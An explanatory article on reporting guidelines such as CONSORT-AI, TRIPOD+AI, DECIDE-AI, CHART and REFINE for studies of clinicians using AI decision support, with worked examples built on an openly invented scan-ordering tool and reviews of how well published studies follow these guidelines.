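# Reporting studies of clinicians working with AI: CONSORT-AI, TRIPOD+AI, DECIDE-AI and the outcomes they leave out

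## What studies of clinicians using AI measure, and what a reporting guideline does

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a doctor or nurse advice about a particular patient, such as a likely diagnosis or a suggestion to order a test. Many newer systems use artificial intelligence (AI), such as programs trained on thousands of earlier scans to read new ones, or large language models, which generate the text in chatbots. Usually a clinician considers the software's output along with what else they know about the patient, then makes the decision.

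A report on a clinical AI system has to describe the people using it as well as the program, and authors have tended to describe the program better. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) lists what reports of clinical AI studies covered poorly, including who the users were, how investigators chose them and what training they got. Medicine's usual remedy is a reporting guideline, a checklist of the minimum a study report should contain, normally agreed by expert consensus. Among the guidelines that deal with AI, TRIPOD+AI covers prediction models, DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use with patients, and CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials.

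### Clinician alone, AI alone, clinician with AI

An accurate AI system may help the clinicians who use it, make no difference, or do harm. AI helped in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), which tested 97 clinicians, three quarters of them kidney specialists, on difficult written cases. Clinicians without AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 37.2% of the time, compared with 57.5% for clinicians who saw a suggestion from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

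A reader needs to know how the clinician performs alone, how the AI performs alone and how the clinician performs with the AI. An AI system's standalone performance is its accuracy without a clinician. A human-AI team study measures the decisions of clinicians who have the system's output, and its result can be almost anywhere relative to the other two figures. Bentegeac and colleagues compare their trial with an earlier one by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In that trial, physicians with a chatbot did not do significantly better than physicians with their usual reference sources (a difference of 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8), although the chatbot alone beat both groups and scored 16 points higher than the group with usual sources. In a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From Tool to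 Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion before they did, 82% when it gave its opinion afterward and 75% with conventional resources, while the AI alone scored 90%.

Wrong AI advice can make clinicians less accurate. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), a randomised survey with written cases, clinicians' accuracy was 4.4% above their unaided baseline with a standard model's predictions and 11.3% below it with systematically biased predictions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating for each. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers simulated the AI and chose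 its error rate, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to supposed software advice, not how any real product performs.

*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) defines two gains from having a human and an AI handle cases together. $T$ is the outcome of a case they handle together, $Y_H$ is the outcome the human would have reached alone, and $Y_A$ is the outcome of the AI alone. The gain over the human, $\Delta_H$, is the average of $T - Y_H$ across all cases, and the gain over the AI, $\Delta_A$, is the average of $T - Y_A$. Under the paper's rule, an organisation should keep the joint arrangement only if each gain exceeds a required margin, which may be zero. In the nephrology trial, $\Delta_H$ is 57.5 − 37.2, or about +20 points, and $\Delta_A$ is 57.5 − 77.1, or about −20. In all six clinical settings that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed, clinicians working with the model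 did better than clinicians alone but worse than the model alone.

Whether $\Delta_A$ should count is disputed. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that what matters in practice is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, partly because regulators require human oversight. If nobody may deploy the AI alone, the combination may be worth using even if it performs worse than the AI. The AI's standalone result is still worth reporting because it shows how much correct advice clinicians failed to use. In the nephrology trial, 178 answers started out wrong when the AI's suggestion was right, and clinicians corrected only 85 of them. Of the 69 answers that started out right when the AI's suggestion was wrong, only one changed for the worse. The standalone result needs to be reported with its test conditions because, as Bentegeac and colleagues point out, a written case offers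 curated information around a single diagnosis, unlike a real patient's record.

The "clinician alone" result also depends on how a study measures it. In the nephrology trial, clinicians in the AI arm answered each case once before they saw the suggestion, and they got 25.4% right, compared with 37.2% in the arm without AI. Perhaps people who expect a hint put less effort into their first answer. The gain from AI is 32 points over the AI arm's first answers and 20 points over the arm without AI. Some studies have no unaided baseline. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 22 physicians received ChatGPT's unaltered advice and another 22 received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the second group scored 14 points lower. This design compares bad advice with good advice, so it cannot show whether the physicians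 would have done better with none.

Clinicians who have access to an AI tool don't always use it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) includes an experiment in which 101 physicians handled consultations with no AI, with a chatbot, or with any resource they liked. They did better in both conditions that allowed AI, although some never used it, and the gap was wider when the researchers grouped physicians by what they had actually used. The wider gap is weaker evidence, because physicians chose whether to use the tool and those keen to use it may differ in other ways. But if a study finds no benefit and doesn't report how often the tool was used, readers cannot tell whether the tool didn't help or physicians didn't use it.

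Few studies of clinicians using AI collect enough data to explain their results. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and sorted their outcomes into clinicians' performance with AI (33 studies), their attitudes to it, such as trust (20), and their actions, such as whether they took its advice (18). Only five studies measured all three.

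### Four stages of testing

Researchers normally test a system in steps, roughly as drug companies do. They first run it on past records for which they already know the answers, which measures its standalone performance without involving a clinician. A hospital may then run the system on current patients in "shadow mode", where nobody acts on the output. This step matters because performance can change a good deal even when the clinic's patients differ only slightly from those in the training data.

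Clinicians in a reader study judge a fixed set of cases with and without AI, with no effect on patient care. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, 13 readers looked for eight kinds of abnormality. With AI they caught 88.5% of the abnormal findings, against 54.2% without, and they raised fewer false alarms. These results show what clinicians can do with AI when the cases are prepared in advance and no patients are waiting.

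Early live evaluation is the first small-scale use of a system where its advice affects the care of real patients. Investigators look mainly at safety and at human factors, meaning how people interact with the system and its surroundings. They seldom have enough patients or users to determine whether care improved. Randomised trials test that by assigning clinicians or patients by chance to care with or without the system. Vasey and colleagues note that the field has no agreed names for its stages, so a study is better classified by whether its decisions affected patients, and whether it had a comparison group large enough to be informative, than by its label.

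Researchers need to describe the clinician's part again at each stage of evaluation, because it can change. It did with AI Consult, a language-model tool that the clinic chain Penda Health built into its electronic records in Kenya. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* covers a version in which the clinician pressed a button and picked one of four prompts. By the time of the randomised trial, the software gave advice automatically while the clinician wrote up the visit, so earlier findings about who pressed the button no longer applied directly. In that trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, who saw 9,691 patients in total. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate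 treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not have it. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial does not establish a benefit to patients.

How the officers responded to the advice may be part of the reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's high-severity alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 195 in full, 573 in part and 232 not at all. The panel thought their choice was clinically unjustified in 716 cases. A study that measured only the accuracy of the alerts and the rate of treatment failure would have missed this.

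Evidence from live care remains scarce. Of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated settings and two in real clinics. Their entry rules partly explain the imbalance. A study needed at least 30 decision-makers and had to test some factor, such as experience or explanations, that might change the effect of the AI, so a plain comparison of two arms would not qualify. The search also ended in May 2025, before the Kenyan trial had finished.

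### How experts make a guideline

CONSORT, the general guideline for reporting randomised trials, dates from 1996. CONSORT-AI is an extension of it, a set of items added for trials of AI interventions. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes how the items were chosen and gives the vote counts. A search of the American trial registry in May 2019 found 316 AI trials, only seven of which had published results. Liu and colleagues drafted 29 candidate items from this search, an earlier review and the advice of outside experts.

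The next step was a Delphi survey, which uses repeated rounds of questionnaires to draw out a group's common opinion. The organisers invited 169 people, including clinicians, statisticians, journal editors, regulators and patients. Respondents scored every item from 1 to 9, with 7 and above meaning "important and critical", and could propose new items. The first round drew 103 responses and the second 91. Organisers of a Delphi survey normally share the results between rounds. For example, experts in the DECIDE-AI survey saw the first-round results before scoring the revised list, so they could reconsider their scores in light of the others' views.

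In January 2020, 31 of the CONSORT-AI respondents met for two days in Birmingham to discuss the 29 candidate items and 12 additions. They voted anonymously, and an item needed 80% of the vote to be included. An item on how investigators handled poor-quality or missing input data got 77%, so the group reworded it and voted again, and it passed with 97%. The final list had 14 items. In a pilot, 34 people then checked the draft for clarity, after which the organisers changed only the wording.

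A threshold like this favours uncontroversial items. DECIDE-AI had the same 80% rule, and Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that consensus guidelines tend to be conservative. They left out users' trust in the system because there was no accepted way to measure it. An outcome's absence from a checklist is therefore weak evidence that experts thought it unimportant.

Both groups followed the development method of the EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research), which keeps a library of reporting guidelines. Developers register guidelines there while still working on them, as the CONSORT-AI group did sixteen months before publication. Authors and reviewers can search the library for guidelines on a given kind of study. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that CONSORT has improved trial reports, and they expected DECIDE-AI to need its own assessment once people had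 used it.

### Complete reporting, sound method and low risk of bias

A study can report fully what the investigators did and still have an unsound method, one that could not answer their question. Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result systematically in one direction. Vasey and colleagues warn that adherence to their guideline "should not be interpreted as an indication of methodological quality"; reviewers have separate tools for judging that. In the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues disclosed that a configuration error had briefly given some control-arm officers access to AI Consult, and that they had excluded 254 encounters where officers might have worked under the wrong condition. The disclosure let readers judge how much the error mattered but did not correct it.

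An invented trial with made-up numbers can illustrate this. A tool gives emergency physicians yes-or-no advice on whether to order a scan, but the physicians make the final decision. Forty physicians use the tool and 40 work without it. Each sees 25 patients, so there are 1,000 patients per arm.

If the investigators in this invented trial let physicians choose their own arm and said so plainly, the report would be complete but the risk of bias would be high, because physicians who like new software, or who already order fewer scans, might pick the tool. Randomly assigning physicians would guard against that bias, but with only four per arm, the trial would be too small to separate the tool's effect from ordinary differences between doctors, so the method would be unsound for the question. If the investigators ran the full trial well but did not report when the advice appeared or how often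 physicians opened it, the report would be incomplete. If the two arms then ordered the same number of scans, a reader could not tell whether physicians had considered the advice and rejected it or had never seen it.

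## Choosing the guideline that fits the study

Many journals want a completed checklist with the manuscript, so researchers reporting a human-AI team study have to decide which guideline to use. The review summarised in *AI in Healthcare* found 26 guidelines for medical AI, 20 of them written for preclinical or translational research rather than for prospective evaluation in the clinic. *Lack of methodological rigor and limited coverage* (2025) found a good deal of overlap between guidelines, particularly in medical imaging. The study's design is a better guide to the choice than the guideline's name, since guidelines with "AI" in the title suit quite different studies. Five questions settle most cases.

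1. Does the study test a model, or clinicians using it? For standalone performance, TRIPOD+AI fits a model that predicts a diagnosis or outcome, STARD-AI fits a test of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD-LLM fits most tasks given to a large language model. For example, *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios* tested two language models by themselves and followed TRIPOD-LLM.

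2. Does the advice reach real patients? If it doesn't, the study is a reader study or an experiment with written or simulated cases. None of the guidelines was made for either.

3. Did the investigators form the groups by chance? If so, CONSORT-AI covers the report and SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, the plan that investigators write beforehand. Without randomisation, DECIDE-AI fits the first small-scale use. A larger study falls under STROBE, the general guideline for observational studies, in which investigators record what happens without assigning anyone to a treatment. A small randomised pilot can need both DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI.

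4. Whom did they randomise? If investigators assign clinicians, the analysis has to allow for the fact that one person decides for many patients. In the invented scan trial, where each physician sees 25 patients, the usual correction multiplies the number of patients needed by 1 + (25 − 1)ρ. Here ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike the results of one physician's patients are. If ρ were 0.05, the factor would be 2.2, and the 1,000 patients in each arm would carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. CONSORT has an extension for such cluster trials.

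5. Is the system a chatbot or another large language model? If so, the authors need a second checklist to describe it, alongside the one for the study design. Huo, Collins and colleagues, in *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, a 2025 article in *npj Digital Medicine*, advise authors of trials and cohort studies to keep using CONSORT and STROBE in addition to any guideline for generative AI.

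That article sorts studies by whether the model gives health advice, predicts outcomes or produces documents, or helps write a manuscript. It has no heading for studies of clinicians working with the model.

### How much the guidelines cover clinicians

The gap extends beyond generative AI. *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation* (Evans, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 frameworks for developing, evaluating, reporting or appraising decision support built from patient data. Nine made no recommendations about healthcare practitioners, and five of those were reporting guidelines. Most of the others treated practitioners as end users, with recommendations on who they are, what training they need and how they interact with the output. Nine of the reporting guidelines had a formal checklist, but only four of these (TRIPOD+AI,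 SPIRIT-AI, CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI) called for any information about the clinicians using the system.

Clinicians can also contribute as experts. They know which decision needs support, which variables make clinical sense and which predictions look wrong. None of the reporting guidelines with a checklist requires such input. Evans and colleagues say that no reporting guideline does, but the reporting guidance in their review includes the evidence standards of NICE, the body that assesses health technologies for the English health service. Those standards require evidence that professional experts find a technology useful and relevant.

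Evans and colleagues worry that researchers treat reporting guidelines as instructions on method and so neglect subjects that the checklists omit, but they did not measure whether this happens. Authors can guard against it by stating in a few sentences which clinicians helped to design the system or the study, when, and what changed as a result. In the invented scan trial, emergency physicians from outside the trial might have decided which scans counted as necessary. The report would then give their number and describe how they settled disagreements.

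### Written and simulated cases

A study that randomises clinicians to answer written cases is a randomised experiment, but nobody receives care in it. The trial by Goh and colleagues, with 50 physicians, was of this kind. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes another, which randomised 92 physicians to work through five patient-management cases with or without GPT-4. Those with the model scored 6.5 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case. A trial using written cases cannot show whether physicians in a busy clinic would spend the extra time.

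CONSORT-AI is the nearest fit, provided the authors make clear that the clinicians are the participants and the cases are the test material. *Reporting guidelines for health care simulation research* (2016), which extends CONSORT and STROBE to simulation studies, can supplement it. Under two of the items in *Simulation-Based Research Extensions for the CONSORT Statement*, authors include the word "simulation" or "simulated" in the abstract or key terms and state whether simulation is the subject of the research or only its method. In a study of an AI tool, it is nearly always the method. Whether a written case counts as simulation is debatable, but following both items takes only a sentence or two and prevents readers from mistaking the results for results in patients.

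Some studies fit even less well because the investigators randomise neither clinicians nor patients. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with a patient simulated by a language model. A computer drew each case at random from a pool of 40 and assigned it to one of two conditions, with or without an AI assistant on screen. Every physician therefore worked in both conditions, as in a reader study, though usually on different cases. The report of such a study has to give the number of cases each physician handled in each condition, and the analysis has to allow for differences between physicians and between cases, as this one did. The report also has to define "without AI". The unassisted physicians in this study could use no outside reference,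 whereas those in the trial by Goh and colleagues had their usual sources, so the two comparisons don't measure the same benefit.

Cusacovich and colleagues judged that trial registration did not apply because they enrolled no patients, but they published the protocol, data and analysis code. Registration would still have been useful, because the result depended on the choice of outcome. Physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones, a statistically significant difference. They listed it first in 57% and 47.8%, and that difference was inconclusive. A dated public registration lets readers check whether investigators chose the top-three measure before they saw the data, and investigators can register a study without patients just as easily.

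### Reader studies and before-and-after studies

Reader studies are common and regulators rely on them, but they have no reporting guideline of their own. STARD-AI is the closest, because most reader studies measure diagnostic accuracy. A dedicated guideline doesn't seem to be in development either. The EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* lists seven projects under its heading for AI and modelling, and none concerns reader studies or clinicians working with AI.

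COMET Initiative's *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* describes a plan to agree a core outcome set for reader studies of medical images, running from June 2026 to July 2028. A core outcome set is a minimum list of things that every study of a given kind should measure, so it governs what investigators collect rather than what they report. The organisers want the set to cover more than accuracy. Until it exists, investigators running reader studies can borrow DECIDE-AI's items on users.

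Before-and-after studies have the opposite problem. The tool affects real patients, often thousands of them, but nobody is randomised. Typically a hospital switches the software on for everyone and compares the months before with the months after. STROBE covers the patients and the possible confounding factors, but it has nothing specific to software. Evans and colleagues tabulate the stages each framework covers. STARE-HI, a 2009 guideline for evaluations of health information systems, is the only reporting guideline in their table that extends to routine deployment and later monitoring. It is also one of the nine frameworks with no recommendation about practitioners. Researchers therefore have to add their own account of the clinicians, again using DECIDE-AI as a model.

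Suppose the invented hospital had turned on its scan tool without running a trial. Physicians ordered scans for 400 of 1,000 patients in the three months before and 340 of 1,000 in the three months after. The tool might explain the fall of 6 percentage points, but so might new physicians, patients who were less sick or a shortage of scanner time. To help readers weigh these explanations, the authors would report the dates of the launch and every software update, how many physicians opened the tool's advice, and how many worked in both periods. If 60 of the 80 physicians worked in both periods, comparing scan rates for only those 60 would remove the effect of staff turnover, but not the other effects.

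### Free conversation with a language model

A tool that answers yes or no gives every physician the same kind of advice, but a chatbot's advice depends on what each physician asks. If the invented scan tool were a chatbot, one physician might paste in the whole record and ask for a recommendation, while another might decide first and then ask for reasons to agree. A report that gave only the model and its settings would describe both as the same intervention. CHART and REFINE, two guidelines published after the search by Evans and colleagues ended in September 2024, might be expected to cover such differences in use.

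CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, is for studies of chatbots that summarise medical evidence or give health advice. In *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025) first reviewed 137 such studies and found that fewer than 40% reported basic details such as the date of the queries or the number of chat sessions. They then surveyed 531 people and held meetings of a 48-member panel before settling on 12 items with 39 subitems.

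The checklist works well when investigators put questions to a chatbot and grade the answers. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information* followed it for a study with no patients or simulated consultations, in which the unit of analysis was the chatbot's response. Much of the literature seems to be of this kind. *Critical Appraisal Tools for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Studies* found only six primary studies of chatbots, of which five used sets of questions or scenarios and one tested clinicians.

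CHART does not cover clinicians who read a model's response and then make a decision. Its items on people cover only those who develop the prompts, those who evaluate the responses, and any patients or members of the public who take part in either task. The items on prompts are also written for a set of study prompts that authors can print, but in free conversation each physician writes their own prompts and the next question depends on the last answer. The CHART statement excludes randomised trials and prospective cohort studies. Huo and colleagues plan extensions for these designs and meanwhile encourage authors to use CHART together with CONSORT or STROBE. CHART's item on providing all of the chatbot's output is well worth borrowing. For a team study, that means providing every conversation, with patient details removed or access restricted where the patients are real.

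*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It lists 44 items for studies of language models and other foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Authors report whether users had a single exchange or a longer conversation, and whether the model retained anything from earlier sessions. They also report the role, experience and AI familiarity of whoever operated the model, and how many attempts those people made. Other items cover where the model entered the clinical workflow, the intended user, and any logging of interactions.

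REFINE also has an item on clinical utility, where results for clinicians working with the model belong, but its examples are all benefits, such as better diagnostic accuracy, shorter decision times or more confident clinicians. None of the 44 items covers how the same clinicians perform without the model, how often they accept or reject its advice, or what they do when it is wrong. Mese and colleagues let authors mark items "not applicable" so that the checklist can fit different designs, but authors who see their study as a test of the model could skip workflow and utility altogether. The panel may have had a particular kind of study in mind, since 68% of the contributors worked in radiology-driven AI, and nobody outside the group piloted the checklist before its release.

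REFINE covers the conversation with the model and the person holding it, but not what the person and the model achieve together. For a randomised trial, Mese and colleagues recommend CONSORT-AI for the design and REFINE for the model. Trial authors then have to add the clinicians' decisions themselves, ideally giving the unaided decision, the model's advice and the final decision for each case.

GAMER is easy to pick by mistake because it is a general guideline for generative AI in medical research. *Reporting guideline for the use of Generative Artificial intelligence tools* (Luo, Tham and colleagues, 2025) sets out its nine items, which are for researchers who use these tools in their own work, for instance to draft a protocol, write analysis code or edit a manuscript. Researchers name the tool, identify the passages it contributed to and explain how they checked its output. The items do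 not describe an intervention that clinicians receive. The boundary is a little blurred, because one of the examples that Luo and colleagues quote for the first item is a study of ChatGPT as an adviser on bariatric surgery. In the invented trial, GAMER would apply only if the investigators had used a chatbot for a task such as writing their statistical code, and they would then use it in addition to the guideline for the trial.

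### From study design to guideline

The table gives the nearest guideline for each design and what to use with it.

| Study | Main guideline | Use with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction model tested without clinicians | TRIPOD+AI | – |
| Diagnostic accuracy of an AI system alone | STARD-AI | – |
| Language model tested alone | TRIPOD-LLM, or CHART if it gives health advice | REFINE |
| Reader study | STARD-AI (nearest fit) | DECIDE-AI's items on users |
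| Clinicians or cases randomised, with written or simulated cases | CONSORT-AI (nearest fit) | The CONSORT extension for simulation research |
| First small-scale use with real patients | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI if randomised |
| Randomised trial with real patients | CONSORT-AI; SPIRIT-AI for the protocol | The CONSORT extension for cluster trials, if clinicians are randomised |
| Before-and-after study of a deployed tool | STROBE (nearest fit) | STARE-HI; DECIDE-AI's items on users |
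| Clinicians in free conversation with a language model | The guideline for the study's design, from the rows above | REFINE; CHART's item on providing all output |
| Any study whose authors used generative AI to do or write the research | The guideline for the study's design | GAMER |

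## Reporting a prediction model that clinicians will use: TRIPOD+AI and TRIPOD-LLM

Before the invented scan tool can advise anyone, somebody has to build the model inside it and test it on past patients. A prediction model takes several facts about a patient and returns the probability that the patient has a condition now or that something will happen to them later. The guideline for papers on such models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). Its 2015 checklist dealt mainly with regression, the usual statistical method at the time. In *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) replaced it with one checklist for both regression and machine learning, and told authors to stop using the old one.

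The new checklist has 27 items, divided into 52 subitems. A paper may develop a model, evaluate it (most papers call this validation), or do both, and each subitem is labelled with the kind of study it applies to. Forty apply to every study, eight only to development and four only to evaluation. Most of the subitems concern data and statistics. Seven concern the people who will use the model, the people whose judgement goes into it, or the form in which users receive the output.

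### Users, assessors and thresholds

Under item 3b, every study report should describe the target population, the decision the model supports, the point in a patient's care when it is used, and the intended users. The *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) lists the possible users as healthcare professionals, patients, the public or others. "Healthcare professionals" would therefore satisfy the item, although a trainee on a night shift and a consultant with twenty years' experience may need different things from the same advice. Reports could also give the users' profession, grade and department, which takes one more line.

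Under item 8b, if deciding whether a patient had the outcome took interpretation, as reading a scan does, authors report the assessors' number, qualifications, demographic characteristics and any special training. Item 9c sets the same requirement for people who judged a predictor, which is an input to the model. The predictor assessors matter to a team study because the future user often does the same job. If senior physicians graded patients' tenderness in the development data and junior ones grade it in practice, the model may receive different inputs and perform differently.

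Item 12e covers the measures of performance. The expected minimum is discrimination, meaning how well the model separates patients with the outcome from those without it, and calibration, meaning whether about 10% of the patients to whom it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the outcome. Authors can add clinical utility, which is whether acting on the model would do more good than a simpler policy such as scanning everybody. They usually show this with a decision curve, a plot of net benefit over a range of thresholds. For a threshold $p_t$,

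$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}$$

where $TP$ is the number of patients the model flags correctly, $FP$ the number it flags wrongly and $n$ the number of patients in the data.

Suppose the investigators test the invented scan tool on 2,000 past emergency visits, and 200 of those patients needed a scan. At a threshold of 5%, the tool advises a scan for 180 of the 200 and for 630 of the 1,800 who didn't need one. A 5% threshold means accepting 19 unnecessary scans for one necessary scan, so each unnecessary scan counts as 1/19 of a necessary one. The tool's net benefit is 180/2,000 − (630/2,000)/19, or about 0.073. Scanning everyone would give 200/2,000 − (1,800/2,000)/19, or about 0.053. The difference of about 0.02 is equivalent to about two more necessary scans per 100 patients with no more unnecessary ones.

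This calculation assumes that physicians always follow the tool's advice. If they instead scanned a random half of the 1,190 patients for whom the tool advised against it, the advantage over scanning everyone would halve. If they overrode the tool only for the 20 patients it had missed, the advantage would rise to about 0.03. The 2,000 records can't show which is closer to what physicians would do with the tool, because the physicians in them worked without it.

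Under item 15, authors report whether the model gives a probability or a category and, if it gives a category, what the thresholds are and why they were chosen. For a tool that shows only "scan" or "don't scan", the threshold largely determines what the physician sees, since probabilities of 6% and 90% can produce the same advice.

The last two of the seven cover the model in daily use. Under 27a, authors explain what should happen when an input is missing or of poor quality, and if they propose a way to fill the gap, they should have tested it. Item 11 separately covers missing data in the study itself. A statistician has time to estimate a missing value from thousands of other records, but a physician with one patient needs the tool either to work without the value or to give no prediction. Under 27b, authors state whether users have to handle the input data or interact with the model,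 and what expertise or training those users need.

Item 6c is also relevant to clinicians, although it isn't about users. It covers treatment, including any that patients received between the prediction and the outcome. If nurses on a ward already respond to a model's warnings of deterioration, some of the patients it flagged will not deteriorate, and an evaluation on those records would count successful warnings as false alarms. Authors who evaluate a model at a hospital that already uses it should therefore report that, along with what staff did in response to the warnings, if they know.

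### A compliant report on the invented scan tool

The table gives short entries that would satisfy the seven items in a development paper. All the details are invented.

| Item | Applies to | Entry for the invented scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| 3b, intended users | All studies | Emergency physicians deciding whether to order a scan for an adult, after the first examination |
| 8b, outcome assessors | All studies | Two emergency physicians, aged 41 and 56, one woman and one man, judged from the full record whether each patient had needed a scan |
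| 9c, predictor assessors | All studies | Thirty physicians, with a median of six years' experience, graded tenderness from 1 to 3; the paper tabulates their age and sex |
| 12e, performance measures | All studies | Discrimination, calibration and net benefit, with the reasons for choosing them |
| 15, output and thresholds | Development only | "Scan" at a probability of 5% or more; a panel of physicians chose 5% because they would accept 19 unnecessary scans for one necessary scan |
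| 27a, poor input data | Development only | With no tenderness grade, the tool gives no advice and displays the reason |
| 27b, interaction and expertise | Development only | The physician enters the tenderness grade and reads the advice; any qualified emergency physician can do this after a ten-minute demonstration |

A reader of this paper would learn what the tool would have advised for each past patient and how often that advice would have been right. The entry for item 27b describes only how the developers expect physicians to use the tool. The reader would not learn whether physicians would look at the advice before or after making up their minds, whether they would follow it (their reliance on it), how long they would take, or whether they would order fewer scans.

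### What an evaluation paper may leave out

If a second hospital tests the finished tool on its own records, items 15, 27a and 27b no longer apply. Its paper could comply in full without explaining the 5% threshold, what the tool does when the tenderness grade is missing, or what a physician has to enter. The paper would still have to name the intended users under item 3b. If the hospital sorted patients into new risk groups, the expanded checklist would call for an explanation of how and why under item 12g, which applies only to evaluations. But if the hospital kept the developers' threshold, the paper would not have to discuss it, even though a threshold that suited the first hospital might not suit one with fewer scanners.

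This division is reasonable. Collins and colleagues wrote the guideline for papers on how well a model predicts, and they list others, such as DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI, for later stages. They describe their items as a minimum to which authors may add. Someone evaluating another team's model may have only its code and a dataset, and may not know what the screen will look like. The final subitem, 27c, also prompts every study team to discuss next steps, such as a trial.

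The checklist's emphasis may also reflect who developed it. Of the 170 respondents to the first round of its Delphi survey, 70 gave statistics and data science among their fields, 69 gave AI or machine learning and 50 gave clinical work. Human factors does not appear among the fields they reported. Patient and public involvement did get its own item, although its 69% support in the second round fell short of the 70% threshold and it was discussed only because the steering group put it forward. There is no equivalent item for clinicians, and the closest is item 9a, for development papers, where input from clinical experts is one way authors might report choosing the predictors.

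The defence works for clinicians' decisions, which a study of past records cannot measure. It works less well for thresholds, missing inputs and required expertise, since these affect how accurate the advice will be at the new hospital. Leaving them to later stages also assumes that those stages will happen. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for intensive care patients with sepsis, found a prospective evaluation in only three of 75 studies. For most models, an evaluation on past records may therefore be the last study published.

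The gap affects few papers, because research teams rarely evaluate a model without also developing one. Whittle, Legha and colleagues, in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement*, looked at 287 cancer prediction studies published in June and July 2023. Eighty-nine tested a model on data not used to develop it, and 78 of those tested a model from the same paper, so the development items would apply too. Only three papers evaluated a model without developing one. A hospital would most like to have this kind of paper, because the researchers had no new model of their own to promote. An evaluator can close the gap by answering items 15, 27a and 27b anyway, in a sentence each, or by writing that the developers never published the information.

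### How well authors follow TRIPOD+AI

Even where the items on users apply, authors mostly leave them out. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, scored 53 studies that had developed and externally validated models to predict how COVID-19 patients would fare. The 22 studies that used machine learning met an average of 28.4% of the applicable TRIPOD+AI items. Only two met item 3b on intended users. Fifteen met item 15 on the output, six met item 27b on user interaction, and none met item 27a on poor input data. Item 8b applied to one study and item 9c to two, and no study met either.

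None of the 22 met item 12e on performance measures either, but that doesn't mean they reported no performance. Partheniadis and colleagues credited an item only if every part of it was present, and most of the papers failed because they didn't give results for every time point they had evaluated. Two larger limits of the audit are that one reviewer did nearly all the scoring, after a second had checked a tenth of it, and that all the studies came out between 2020 and 2023, before TRIPOD+AI existed. The 28.4% is therefore a baseline and cannot show whether the guideline works. The other 31 studies, which used conventional regression, averaged 38.1%, but they were scored on the shorter 2015 checklist, so the gap doesn't establish that machine learning researchers report less carefully.

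Reviews in other fields also found poor reporting about users. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a 2025 review of 28 studies of cancer patients, found much higher average adherence, at 60%, but the items on poor data and user interaction averaged 23%. *Mortality Risk Prediction Models for People With Kidney Failure*, a 2025 review of 50 studies, found that none met all the criteria for usability in current care, the heading that contains items 27a and 27b.

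Studies assess clinical utility somewhat more often, perhaps because researchers can calculate it without consulting a user. Whittle and colleagues, who scored the papers they reviewed on the 2015 checklist, found that 33 of the 89 external validations (37%) assessed clinical utility, while 57 (64%) assessed calibration. In the sepsis review, 37 of 75 studies assessed utility with a decision curve or another method.

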